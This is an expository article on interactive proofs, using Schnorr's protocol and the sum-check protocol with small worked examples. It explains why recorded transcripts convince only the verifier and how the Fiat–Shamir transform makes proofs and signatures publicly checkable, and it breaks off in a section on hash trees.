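# Why interactive proofs convince only the challenger, and how the Fiat–Shamir transform makes them publicly checkable

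## How a proof by challenge and response works

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks random questions about the claim and decides from the answers whether to accept it. If the claim is false, the prover will very probably fail on one of the questions, and this is the verifier's only reason to believe the claim when every answer passes. Someone who reads a record of the exchange afterwards lacks this reason, because the record does not show where the questions came from. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir presented in 1986, takes the questions from a hash function instead, so the prover can write the proof alone and anybody can check it.

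Interactive proofs are slightly older than the transform. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasts them with proofs that can be written in a book and compares them to a lecture, where listeners can interrupt at doubtful points and get an answer. An honest prover with a true claim should succeed almost every time, and no prover, however clever, should get a false claim accepted except with very small probability. The 1985 paper and its longer journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), both point out that the verifier need not trust the prover or know anything about it. The verifier only has to trust "the randomness of its own coin tosses", which nobody else watched.

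### One run of Schnorr's protocol

The standard small example comes from Schnorr's *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards*. A smart card, which has little computing power, must show a terminal that it holds a secret key without revealing the key.

The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Take the number g = 2 and multiply it by itself repeatedly:

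| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The eleventh power is 1 again, so the row starts over and exponents matter only modulo 11. Mathematicians say that 2 has order 11.

The prover has a secret, x = 7, and publishes y = 2^7 mod 23 = 13. The statement (the exact claim together with all its public inputs) is "I know a number x for which 2^x = 13 modulo 23." One run of the proof has three messages.

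1. The prover picks a random number r between 0 and 10, here r = 4, and sends a = 2^4 = 16. This is the commitment. Only one value of r gives 16, so the prover cannot change its mind about r later.
2. The verifier picks a random number c between 0 and 10, here c = 3, and sends it. This is the challenge.
3. The prover sends the response z = r + cx modulo 11. That is 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 3.

The verifier now checks whether g^z equals a·y^c. On the left, 2^3 = 8. On the right, 13^3 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves a remainder of 8. The two sides agree, so the verifier accepts. An honest prover always passes because g^(r + cx) equals g^r · (g^x)^c, which is a·y^c.

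The transcript of the run is the record of its messages, (16, 3, 3). The terms commitment, challenge, response and transcript are current, and *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a working draft for an internet specification, uses them in the same way. The draft's simplest case is Schnorr's protocol, and it lists anonymous credentials and blind signatures among the systems that depend on protocols with this structure.

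With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by looking up 13 in the table and reading off 7. In practice the order of g is a number of around 256 bits, which makes such a table impossible. Finding x from y is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a fast method for solving it on ordinary computers. On a large quantum computer, Shor's algorithm would give an exponential speed-up, as Keeler and Smyth (2026) explain in *Secrecy and Verifiability*.

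### Why a prover without the secret fails

The verifier saw one equation come out right. Why should that persuade it that the prover knows x?

Suppose that the prover, having sent 16, could have answered a challenge of 5 as well as the challenge of 3. The right answer to 5 is 4 + 35 = 39, which leaves 6 modulo 11. So there would be two true equations with the same commitment in them:

2^3 = 16 · 13^3 and 2^6 = 16 · 13^5.

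Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the 16 and leaves 2^3 = 13^2. Since 13 is 2^x, this gives 3 = 2x modulo 11, and the only solution is the secret, x = 7. The same calculation recovers x from the answers z and z′ to any two different challenges c and c′: x = (z − z′)/(c − c′) modulo 11. The division is always possible because 11 is prime.

So a prover who has good answers to two challenges for the same commitment either has x or can compute it with one line of arithmetic. A prover who cannot work out x therefore has a good answer to at most one of the eleven challenges for a given commitment. The verifier picks its challenge at random after receiving the commitment, so this prover passes with probability at most 1/11. The prover can reach 1/11 by guessing the challenge in advance and building a commitment to suit the guess. If the verifier revealed its challenge before receiving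 the commitment, a prover could always pass without knowing x, so the protocol would prove nothing.

A cheating prover might also toss coins of its own, and do well on some commitments and badly on others. To handle this, Damgård (2010), in *On Σ-protocols*, imagines a table with a row for every way the prover's coins can fall, a column for every challenge, and a 1 wherever the verifier would accept. If no row held more than one 1, at most one entry in eleven could be a 1. A prover who succeeds more often than that must therefore have rows with two 1s, and any such row reveals the secret. Damgård's procedure for finding one is to run the prover until it succeeds, rewind it to just after it sent its commitment, and try other challenges. The further the prover's success rate is above 1/11, the less time this takes.

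The rewinding also explains what it means for a machine to "know" x, even though x may never appear in the machine's memory in a recognisable form. Under the definition that Damgård uses, which comes from Bellare and Goldreich, a machine knows x if someone can use the machine to compute x efficiently.

The soundness error is the greatest probability that a verifier accepts a false statement in one run. In Schnorr's protocol, only the claim to know x can be false, because some x with 2^x = 13 exists whether or not anybody knows it. Damgård therefore calls the error here the knowledge error. In the small example, it is 1/11.

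A one-in-eleven chance of cheating successfully is far too high for serious use, so the verifier can require several runs, each with a new commitment and a new random challenge, and accept only if every run passes. The challenges are independent, so the probabilities multiply. A prover without x passes two runs with probability 1/121, five with 1/161,051, and ten with about one in 26 billion. An honest prover still passes every time. The runs can happen in parallel, with all the commitments in one message and all the challenges in the next, and Damgård notes that protocols of Schnorr's type keep their properties when run this way. A larger group can also reduce the error. If the challenge is a string of t random bits and the order of g is larger than 2^t, a single run has an error of 1/2^t, so one run is enough when t = 128.

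In either case, the prover must choose a new r for every commitment. If it used r = 4 twice and answered the challenges 3 and 5, the verifier would have the two equations above and could solve them for the secret.

### Public coins and private coins

In Schnorr's protocol, the verifier sends only one message, a random number, and keeps nothing secret. A protocol is called public-coin if every verifier message consists of fresh random bits.

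In a private-coin protocol, by contrast, the verifier hides its coin tosses from the prover. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff give an example in which the prover shows that one number is *not* a square modulo another. Suppose the claim is that 5 is not a square modulo 23, which is true (the table above lists the eleven squares). The verifier picks a random number, such as 3, squares it to get 9, and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends 9. On tails it sends 22, the remainder when 5 × 9 = 45 is divided by 23. The prover must then say which side came up. Because 5 is not a square, the heads message is always a square and the tails message never is, so a prover able to recognise squares is always right. If the claim were about 6, which is a square (11 × 11 leaves 6), both messages would be random squares and the prover could only guess. Its chance of guessing n tosses correctly would be 1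 in 2^n. The coin must stay hidden because a prover who could see it would answer correctly even when the claim was false.

The numbers are again small for illustration. Anyone can quickly test whether a number is a square modulo a prime like 23. The proof becomes useful when the modulus is a large number whose prime factors the verifier does not know.

Private-coin and public-coin protocols can prove exactly the same claims. In 1985 Goldwasser and colleagues believed that private coins would let a verifier check more, but the journal version of their paper reports that Goldwasser and Sipser had since proved the two equivalent. The difference still matters for the Fiat–Shamir transform, because a hash function can replace a verifier that keeps no secrets.

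### What the verifier learns

The coin-tossing example can leak information to a verifier that breaks the rules. Such a verifier can send the number 42 in place of its first message and learn from the prover's reply whether 42 is a square, which it may have been unable to find out alone.

A protocol has zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, even when the verifier cheats. Goldwasser and colleagues make this precise by requiring that the verifier could have computed everything it sees for itself, using a procedure called a simulator, given only that the statement is true. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, described the idea to mathematicians as giving strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover has a proof of it, without giving any further information about the proof.

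Schnorr's protocol meets a weaker version of this. The response z = r + cx hides x behind the random r, and a verifier who chooses its challenge honestly learns nothing else. Damgård says the question is open for a verifier who chooses challenges strategically from a large set. Nobody has shown that such a verifier could extract x over many runs, but the usual method for proving this impossible does not work.

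Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates the practical use with passwords. Alice chooses a random password and publishes its hash. Later she wants to show Bob that she is the person who published it. She could send him the password, but then he could impersonate her from then on. A zero-knowledge proof that she knows a password with that hash convinces him and leaves him no better able to impersonate her.

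### Hash functions, proofs and arguments

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Anyone can compute it, and the same input always gives the same output. Under SHA-256, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3, and knowing the first doesn't help predict the second. Alice's scheme needs the function to be one-way, meaning nobody can use the published hash to find a password that produces it. Many other uses also need it to be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

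A prover can commit to a large file by sending only its hash. If the hash function is collision-resistant, the prover has to answer a later question about page 312 from the file it hashed. But there are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two of them and answer from whichever one suited the challenge.

This is the technical difference between a proof and an argument. A proof is sound against any prover, while an argument is sound only against provers with bounded computing power. Thaler describes an argument as a system in which convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, so long as finding one would take an exorbitant amount of computation. *Fiat–Shamir for Highly Sound Protocols is Instantiable*, by Mittelbach and Venturi, makes the same distinction. Schnorr's protocol is a proof. The division that extracted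 x = 7 assumed nothing about the prover's computer, and a prover powerful enough to calculate x from y would know x, so its claim would be true. With an argument, a bound on computing power that looks generous now may not hold in thirty years. That is a serious concern for a record somebody means to keep, though hardly for unlocking a door.

The verifier in the example has good reason to be convinced, because it chose the 3 itself, at random, after seeing the 16. But it may also need a record that convinces others. It may be an auditor who has examined a company's AI system and must now report to a regulator, or to a foreign government that was not present. The auditor has only three numbers and its own word about the order in which they came. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 1985 that a proof everyone can check without interaction is much harder to write, because its author must answer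 every possible question in advance.

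## Why a recorded exchange does not convince outsiders

A regulator who receives the auditor's three numbers, (16, 3, 3), can confirm in a minute that they satisfy the equation g^z = a·y^c. But this is evidence that the prover knows x only if the commitment, 16, came before the challenge, 3, and the prover could not have predicted the challenge. The regulator cannot check either condition from the transcript, which lists the commitment, challenge and response in that order even if they were produced in a different one.

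This leaves two ways to fabricate a record that passes the verifier's check. Someone can write the numbers down out of order, without a prover, or the verifier can tell the prover the challenge in advance.

### Writing the transcript backwards

Suppose someone who does not know x wants a transcript that passes the check for y = 13. In a real run, the prover needs x to compute the response. The forger does not need x, because they choose the commitment last, after the challenge and the response.

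1. Pick a challenge at random, say c = 5.
2. Pick a response at random, say z = 9.
3. Compute the one commitment that makes the equation true. Since g^z must equal a·y^c, the commitment has to be a = g^z·y^(−c), which is g^z divided by y^c.

The table of powers gives 2^9 = 6, and 13^5 leaves a remainder of 4. Dividing by 4 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves 1. So a = 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves 13. (That this is the same number as y is an accident of the small example.)

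The finished transcript is (13, 5, 9). A regulator who checks it finds 6 on the left and 13 × 4 = 52 on the right, which also leaves a remainder of 6. The transcript passes even though the forger never used x.

These three steps form a simulator, a procedure that produces realistic transcripts without the prover's secret. It is little help against a live verifier, who would answer the commitment 13 with the challenge 5 only one time in eleven. The simulator can produce a written transcript only because nobody is there to require that the commitment come first.

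Forged transcripts are realistic in the exact sense that forging produces each transcript with the same probability as a real run. In a real run, the prover picks r from eleven numbers and the verifier picks c from eleven, which makes 121 equally likely combinations, each with its own transcript. The forger picks c and z from eleven numbers each, which also makes 121 equally likely combinations. Each pair of c and z leaves exactly one value of a that satisfies the check, so both procedures draw from the same 121 transcripts, each with probability 1/121. The forger would have produced the auditor's genuine (16, 3, 3) by picking c = 3 and z = 3, and an honest prover would have produced the forged (13, 5, 9) with r = 7 and a challenge of 5.

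This means that no expert can tell from a transcript where it came from. The definition that Goldwasser and colleagues gave in 1989 uses a judge, who receives a sample from one of two sources and must say which. If the verdict does not depend on the true source, one source can stand in for the other. The definition comes in three strengths, which differ in how much material the judge sees and how long the judge may study it. Schnorr's protocol with an honest verifier meets the strongest. Even with unlimited transcripts and time, the judge does no better than guessing at random.

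Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this idea in their 1985 paper with the example of a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could have typed out the same conversation at home, with the same probability, the call would teach the reporter nothing and is not worth making. The example was about what the reporter learns, but it applies equally to the reporter's readers, who see only a typed page and cannot tell whether the reporter made the call.

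Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, concludes that the verifier in a protocol about graphs cannot convince anyone else by showing them the transcript. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover sends a scrambled copy of the first. The verifier picks 1 or 2, and the prover shows how to relabel the chosen graph to get the copy. A forger can pick 1 or 2 beforehand, scramble that graph, and record the copy as if it had come first. For graphs with n points, there are 2 × n! possible rounds that pass, where n! is the number of ways to order n points. Stinson proves that each of these rounds has probability 1/(2 × n!), whether the round is real or forged, so an outsider cannot tell from the transcript whether the prover took part.

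The forger of the graph transcript does not need the graphs to be isomorphic. If they are not, the same steps still produce a record of twenty successful rounds for a false claim.

This assumes that the verifier picks its challenges honestly. If it sent "1" in all twenty rounds, the simulator would match the real transcript only about once in a million attempts. Stinson notes that a simulator fitted to the verifier's habit can fix this for the graph protocol. Schnorr's protocol probably has no such fix. Rotem, in *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited*, proved that no simulator can handle every dishonest verifier just by running it, without inspecting its code, unless discrete logarithms are easy to compute. Naccache and Yifrach-Stav (2023), in *On The Practical Advantage of Committing Challenges in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, point out that a verifier that hashes the commitment to get its challenge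 can end up with a record that nobody could have simulated.

A proof is non-transferable if it convinces its verifier but gives the verifier nothing that would convince a third party. Brassard and Crépeau named this idea in the title of their 1986 paper, *Non-Transitive Transfer of Confidence*. Non-transferability is harmless for many purposes. In *How To Prove Yourself*, Fiat and Shamir concede that a verifier in their identification scheme can write a "credible transcript of an imaginary communication" by choosing both the questions and the answers, so a judge should give it no weight. They add that a shop or a border post mostly needs to catch a forged card on the spot, and that the card itself can be used as evidence in court. Non-transferability is a problem for an audit, because people other than the verifier are supposed to rely on the result.

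### Telling the prover the challenge

A recorded exchange does not convince outsiders even when the protocol lacks zero knowledge, the property that guarantees a simulator, because every protocol of this kind relies on the prover not knowing the next question. Fiat and Shamir call the verifier's role in their scheme "passive but crucial". The verifier's random challenges contain no information, and they prevent cheating only because the prover cannot predict them. If the verifier reveals them in advance, the prover can get a false claim accepted in a run that looks ordinary.

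The sum-check protocol is a good example because it need not hide anything and a version with one variable fits in a few lines. In it, a prover convinces a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over a long list of inputs. Kalai (2025), in *The Sum-Check Protocol*, introduces it to students as a building block for many short proofs that a computer ran a computation correctly.

Both parties know the polynomial f(X) = X + 1, with arithmetic done modulo 17. The true value of f(0) + f(1) is 1 + 2 = 3, but the prover claims it is 5. The protocol runs as follows.

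1. The prover sends a polynomial g of the form mX + b, which it says is f.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random challenge t between 0 and 16, works out f(t) for itself, and accepts if g(t) = f(t).

A verifier could add 1 and 2 itself, and one that knows f could compare g with f directly. Comparing them at a single point is useful when f has many variables and the sum has too many terms to add up.

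The dishonest prover cannot send f itself, because f(0) + f(1) is 3 and the check in step 2 would fail. It has to send a different line, g. Two different lines agree in at most one point, so the prover can pass on at most one of the seventeen possible challenges. If the verifier picks its challenge at random after receiving g, the prover passes with probability at most 1/17.

Now suppose that the verifier has told the prover that the challenge will be 4. The prover needs a line with g(0) + g(1) = 5 and g(4) = f(4) = 5. These conditions are two equations in two unknowns:

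m + 2b = 5 and 4m + b = 5, both modulo 17.

The solution is m = 8 and b = 7, so the prover sends g(X) = 8X + 7. In step 2, g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. In step 3, g(4) = 39, which also leaves 5. The verifier accepts, and the file now contains a correct-looking proof that 1 + 2 = 5.

The same line would have failed on any other challenge. At 5, for example, g(5) = 13 but f(5) = 6. The prover only had to prepare for 4. A colluding verifier can choose any of the sixteen challenges other than 9. The trick is impossible at 9 because g(0) + g(1) = 2·g(9) for every line modulo 17, so a line with the wrong total cannot match f there.

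In realistic uses the polynomial has many variables. With thirty variables that each take the value 0 or 1, the total has more than a billion terms. The prover and verifier then run thirty rounds, each replacing one variable with a random challenge. Kalai shows that the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most dm/|F|, where d is the degree in each variable, m is now the number of variables and |F| is the size of the number system. For d = 1, thirty variables and a prime close to 2^61, this bound is below one in 10^16.

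A single leaked challenge is normally enough to undo this. In Kalai's analysis, a false claim in one round leads to a false claim in the next, unless the challenge falls on a point where the prover's false polynomial agrees with the true one. A prover who knows one challenge in advance can choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point. The claim is true from then on, so the prover can answer all the remaining challenges honestly. The verifier will not detect the original false claim, however carefully it chose the other twenty-nine challenges.

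In Schnorr's protocol, likewise, a prover who knows that the challenge will be 5 can perform (13, 5, 9) live, commitment first.

A prover might also predict or learn the challenge without bribing anyone. The auditor's software might generate its "random" numbers from the time of day, or an intruder might read them off the auditor's computer the night before. Even partial knowledge helps the prover. If a faulty generator produced the number 4 half the time, the line 8X + 7 would pass at least half the time, and the figure of 1/17 would no longer apply.

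### Who has reason to believe the record

A passing transcript is good evidence for the party that chose the challenges, and for anyone who trusts that party to have followed the protocol. They must trust that it chose the challenges at random and kept each one from the prover until the prover had sent the commitment or, in later rounds, the message before the challenge. Anyone else can conclude only that somebody was able to write the transcript. Rotem notes that in a public-coin protocol an outside observer can be convinced too, provided that the observer trusts the verifier to sample its messages properly.

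An auditor has to report every run for the recorded challenges to be random. Suppose the auditor honestly runs the one-variable sum-check over and over with a prover who always sends 8X + 7. After about seventeen tries, the challenge will be 4 and the run will pass. If the auditor files that run and throws the others away, the challenge in the file is not random, because the auditor kept the run for having that challenge. This is true even though the auditor drew every challenge at random and no one leaked anything.

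A regulator reading the transcript has to trust only the auditor's account of how the challenges were chosen. It can redo the arithmetic itself, and it doesn't need to rely on the auditor's opinion of the company. An ordinary written report would require more trust, so the transcript is worth keeping. But it gives no assurance to a foreign government that suspects the auditor of working with the company.

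More rounds do not protect a regulator against collusion between the auditor and the prover. Suppose the regulator puts the chance that the auditor would leak its challenges to a cheating prover at one in a hundred. Ten runs of the small Schnorr protocol reduce the auditor's own risk of accepting a prover who does not know x to about one in 26 billion. The regulator's risk stays at about one in a hundred, because a prover who has the leaked challenges can pass any number of runs.

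Watching the exchange live does not help much either. An observer who sees the 16 go out and the 3 come back can confirm the order of the messages, but cannot tell whether the prover already knew the 3 before sending the 16. To be convinced, the observer has to supply the challenge, either in person or by passing it through the verifier during the run.

### Records that seem to prove more

Some transcripts do convince outsiders, because they contain a witness, which is data that lets anyone check the claim directly. If the claim is that 6 is a square modulo 23, the number 11 is a witness, since 11² = 121 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a logical formula and an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the formula true. A reader who finds such an assignment in a transcript can ignore the rest of the exchange. It doesn't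 matter who wrote it down, when, or in collusion with whom, because nobody can produce one for a formula that can't be made true.

The disadvantage is that the witness is often what the prover wanted to keep secret, like Alice's password. When the claim is about what the prover knows, a witness may also be insufficient proof. A file that contains x = 7 shows that somebody found x, but not that it was the prover rather than the auditor.

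Transcripts can also convince outsiders if together they reveal the secret x. If a prover carelessly uses r = 4 twice, it leaves the transcripts (16, 3, 3) and (16, 5, 6). Neither proves anything to an outsider alone, but anyone who has both can compute x. Nobody could have written the pair without being able to do the same, so the two transcripts convince anyone who sees them, but they also expose the prover's secret.

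The chip in an electronic passport stores the holder's details with a digital signature from the issuing state, and a border officer's reader receives both. In *Efficient Deniable Authentication for Signatures*, Monnerat, Pasini and Vaudenay worry about what a dishonest reader could do with them. They observe that a person's date of birth is hardly a secret, and that the person can always say a published date is wrong, but this denial fails if the state's signature is attached. They propose that the chip prove interactively that it holds a valid signature, which serves as the witness, without handing it over. The officer is then just as sure of the date of birth but has no proof of it to sell. They call this property offline non-transferability because it holds once the exchange is over.

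Signing the messages of a protocol rules out a lone forger but not collusion. Suppose the prover signs the line 8X + 7, and the auditor signs the challenge 4 together with the line it received. The regulator can then be sure that both parties took part and that the auditor had the line when it signed the 4. But the auditor could have told the prover the challenge a week earlier, and both signatures would still be valid. Trusted timestamps don't rule out collusion either, because they can establish when each message existed but not when the prover learned the challenge.

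The signatures do give outsiders somebody to hold responsible. If the auditor also signs a declaration that it drew the challenge at random after receiving the line, it cannot disown that declaration if a leak later comes to light. This may well deter an auditor with a reputation to lose, but outsiders still have to trust that the declaration is true.

*How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, uses a story to examine video recordings, which might seem better because viewers can watch the events happen in order. A cave forks into two passages, and magic words open a hidden door between their far ends. Mick Ali, who knows the words, walks down one of the passages while a television reporter waits outside. The reporter goes to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out which side Mick should come out on. They repeat this, and Mick comes out on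 the correct side forty times in a row. Someone without the words would manage that about once in a trillion attempts.

A jealous reporter from another network films the same scenes with an actor who looks like Mick and doesn't know the words. The actor comes out on the wrong side about half the time, so the reporter cuts those scenes and keeps filming until there are forty good ones, which should take around eighty attempts. In court, the judges and their experts cannot tell the two tapes apart. The first reporter had good reason to be convinced in the cave, but cannot use the tape to convince the court or the viewers.

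Even a single unedited shot would not convince an outsider. Quisquater and colleagues point out that the reporter and the actor can agree beforehand on a list of forty lefts and rights, which the reporter then pretends to make up on the spot. The actor never goes wrong, so there is nothing to cut. At the end of the story, one question replaces the forty because the cave has a great many passages. With a million million passages, cutting out the failures becomes hopeless, but agreeing on the question in advance is as easy as with two.

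Unbroken footage of forty fair coin tosses would be better evidence than a reporter calling out sides from memory, because no one can arrange in advance how a fair coin lands. Viewers would still have to trust the coin and the footage. Parties that do not trust each other's coins can take the challenges from a public randomness beacon or toss the coins jointly.

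## The Fiat–Shamir transform step by step

In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover hashes its commitment together with the statement and uses the result as the challenge. Nobody, including the prover, can know the challenge before the commitment exists, and anyone who reads the proof can compute the same hash. So nobody has to choose the challenge at random or be trusted to have chosen it fairly.

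### The algorithm

For a three-message protocol such as Schnorr's, the prover works alone.

1. Form the commitment a, as in the live protocol.
2. Compute the challenge c = H(statement, a), where H is an agreed hash function.
3. Compute the response z to that challenge.
4. Publish the proof (a, z).

Anyone who wants to check the proof then does two things.

1. Hash the statement and a to recompute c.
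2. Apply the verifier's original test to a, c and z, and accept if it passes.

The proof can leave out the challenge because, as Mittelbach and Venturi note, the checker can compute it. A proof is publicly verifiable if anyone can check it from public data without having taken part.

The small Schnorr example needs a hash function with outputs between 0 and 10. The hash values below are invented, but once the parties agree on a function, everyone gets the same output from the same input. "Statement" means the full claim to know x with 2^x = 13 modulo 23, including the numbers 2, 13 and 23.

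| Input to the hash | Output |
|---|---|
| statement, 18 | 9 |
| statement, 16 | 10 |
| statement, 13 | 2 |
| statement, 6, "Approve" | 8 |
| statement, 6, "Reject" | 3 |

The prover, whose secret is still x = 7, picks a new random r = 6 and computes a = 2^6, which is 18 modulo 23. The table gives the challenge 9. The response is 6 + 9 × 7 = 69, which is 3 modulo 11, so the proof is (18, 3). A checker looks up the hash, gets 9, and tests the usual equation modulo 23. The left side is 2^3 = 8. On the right side, 13^9 reduces to 3, and 18 × 3 = 54 reduces to 8. The two sides match, so the proof passes.

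The auditor's recording from the live run, (16, 3, 3), fails this test because the hash of its commitment is 10, but the recorded challenge is 3. A live transcript can't be turned into a public proof afterwards, so the prover has to write a new one.

A real hash function produces a string of bytes, which the parties must turn into a number in the right range. Dividing one byte by 11 and keeping the remainder would slightly favour 0, 1 and 2, since 256 is not a multiple of 11. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a companion to their working draft on Schnorr-type protocols, specifies taking 16 more bytes than the number needs before dividing. For the toy example that means 17 bytes, which leaves a bias far too small to matter.

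### Why an outsider is convinced

A regulator can tell from the proof (18, 3) that the prover chose the commitment before knowing the challenge, which it could not tell from the auditor's transcript. The challenge 9 is the hash of an input that contains 18, so the prover had to choose 18 before anyone could compute 9, and no auditor could have leaked the challenge in advance.

A transcript written backwards, such as the forged (13, 5, 9), no longer passes, because the hash of the statement with 13 is 2, not 5. The checker therefore tests whether 2^9 equals 13 × 13^2, gets 6 on the left and 12 on the right, and rejects.

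The forger could keep the commitment 13 and look for a response that fits the challenge 2. This means finding a z with 2^z = 12, a discrete logarithm problem that is easy here but infeasible at real sizes. The forger could instead start again with another challenge and response, but these lead to another commitment with another hash. To pick the right challenge, the forger would have to know the commitment's hash before computing the commitment. It can only guess and retry, which takes about eleven attempts in the toy example, so real systems need a far larger set of challenges.

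This argument treats the hash output as if it were a fresh random number. Fiat and Shamir made the same assumption in 1986, when they proved their scheme secure for a "truly random function". Cryptographers now call this idealised function a random oracle. It returns an independent random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. Once a prover has settled on a commitment, getting a challenge from the oracle is much like getting one from an honest verifier. The argument that extracted x = 7 from two answers also carries over. One can run a successful prover until it hashes its commitment, give it a different random value, and collect a second response to the same commitment. Real hash functions, however, are not random oracles. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, describe security in the idealised model as well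 established, but add that people merely assume it carries over to a concrete hash function.

The transform seems to contradict zero knowledge. Schnorr's protocol reveals nothing to an honest verifier because anyone could have written the transcript, but the transform is meant to produce a proof that nobody can write without the secret. Fiat and Shamir saw this problem and concluded that a strong signature scheme cannot have zero knowledge "by definition", because the recipient of a signature could not have produced it alone.

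Later definitions avoid the difficulty by letting the simulator choose some of the random oracle's answers, which no real person can do. The simulator writes (13, 5, 9) backwards as before, then sets the oracle's answer for the statement and 13 to be 5. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner use such a definition in *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, with what they call an explicitly programmable random oracle. Under this definition, a published proof still doesn't help anyone find x. But unlike the live transcript, it gives readers lasting evidence that somebody knew x, and the prover may later wish it could deny this.

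The transform also avoids the open question about verifiers who choose their challenges strategically, because a hash function generates the challenges instead. Orrù and Yun therefore require only that the original protocol be zero-knowledge against an honest verifier.

### Signing a message

Fiat and Shamir wanted a signature scheme that a smart card could run. Their identification scheme already let a card prove its identity to a terminal. To attach a message, the card would send a hash of the message and the commitment instead of the commitment itself. The terminal could then be sure that the message came from the card, but Fiat and Shamir say that this is "not a real signature scheme", since a judge who took no part could not later decide whether the message was authentic.

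The solution was to replace the terminal with the hash function and include the message in the hash's input. In the Schnorr example, suppose the prover signs the message "Approve". It picks r = 9, computes the commitment 2^9 mod 23 = 6, and hashes the statement, the commitment and the message to get the challenge 8. The response is 9 + 8 × 7 = 65, which is 10 modulo 11, so the signature is (6, 10). The checker computes 2^10 mod 23 = 12. It then computes 13^8 mod 23 = 2 and multiplies by the commitment to get 6 × 2 = 12. The two results match, so the signature is valid.

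If someone changes the message to "Reject" and keeps the signature, the hash becomes 3 and the right-hand side becomes 6 × 12 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3. This doesn't match the left-hand side, so the signature fails. To repair it, the forger would need a response to the new challenge, which requires the secret.

Fiat and Shamir's own scheme used square roots modulo a large number instead of discrete logarithms. The card holds several secret square roots. In each round of the live version, the card commits to the square of a random number, the terminal picks a random subset of the secrets, and the card multiplies its random number by the secrets in that subset. To sign a message, the card prepares the squares for all the rounds at once, hashes them with the message, and uses the bits of the hash to choose the subsets.

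The resulting signature contains the selections and the responses but not the commitments, which the checker recomputes. Schnorr's protocol allows this too. From the challenge 9 and the response 3 in the first example, a checker can compute 2^3 divided by 13^9, which leaves 18, and then confirm that the hash of the statement and 18 is 9. The forger used the same calculation to write transcripts backwards, but the checker can use it safely because it then checks the challenge against the hash. Other descriptions, including *From Identification to Signatures*, define the signature as the commitment and the response.

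The same card can identify its owner and sign messages. Fiat and Shamir imagine an access card with 18 secrets that runs one round at the entrance to a building and two at the door of the computer room, and signs an audit trail with the equivalent of four rounds whenever its owner uses the computer. They also warn that using the same secrets for live identification and signing is dangerous in some combinations. In the Schnorr example, a dishonest terminal can receive a commitment, hash it with a message it has chosen, and send the result as the challenge, which should have been random. When the card answers, the terminal has the card's valid signature on that message. A card that does both jobs should therefore use a separate key for each.

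### Protocols with many rounds

The transform began with three-message protocols, but *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* describes the extension to longer ones. The prover computes each challenge by hashing its current message together with the messages from all previous rounds. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the prover's messages, the challenges are

c₁ = H(statement, m₁), c₂ = H(statement, m₁, m₂), c₃ = H(statement, m₁, m₂, m₃),

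and so on to the end.

The sum-check protocol for a polynomial in two variables has two rounds. Take f(X, Y) = XY + Y + 1, with arithmetic modulo 17. The prover claims that the values of f add up to 7 when X and Y each run over 0 and 1. This is true, because the four values are 1, 1, 2 and 3.

1. The prover adds f(X, 0) = 1 and f(X, 1) = X + 2 to get the line g₁(X) = X + 3. A checker can confirm that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 3 + 4 = 7.
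2. The prover hashes the statement and g₁. Suppose the result is 6. Since g₁(6) = 9, the claim is now that f(6, 0) + f(6, 1) = 9.
3. The prover writes down f(6, Y), which is the line g₂(Y) = 7Y + 1. A checker can confirm that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
4. The checker hashes the statement, g₁ and g₂. Suppose the result is 11. It computes g₂(11) = 78 and f(6, 11) = 66 + 11 + 1 = 78, which both leave 10, and accepts.

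The proof consists of the two lines, or four numbers. The prover never needs the last challenge because it has nothing left to send. Orrù and Yun point out that this is true in general.

The false proof that 1 + 2 = 5 worked because the prover knew the test point before choosing its line. Under the transform, the test point is the hash of the line, so if the prover changes the line to pass the test at a particular point, the test point changes too.

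Hashing all the earlier messages has the same effect across rounds. If the prover changes g₁, both challenges change, and g₂ will almost certainly no longer fit. If the second challenge depended on g₂ alone, the prover could fix the second round first and then search for a first round that matches it.

### Long messages and hash trees

In some protocols, the prover's message is a table with millions of entries, and the verifier reads only a few of them. Ben-Sasson and colleagues call a protocol with several such rounds an interactive oracle proof. Reading a few entries can be enough because the prover has to encode its claim so that a false claim makes a large part of the table wrong. If a quarter of the entries must be wrong, the chance that fifty random positions miss all of them is less than one in a million.

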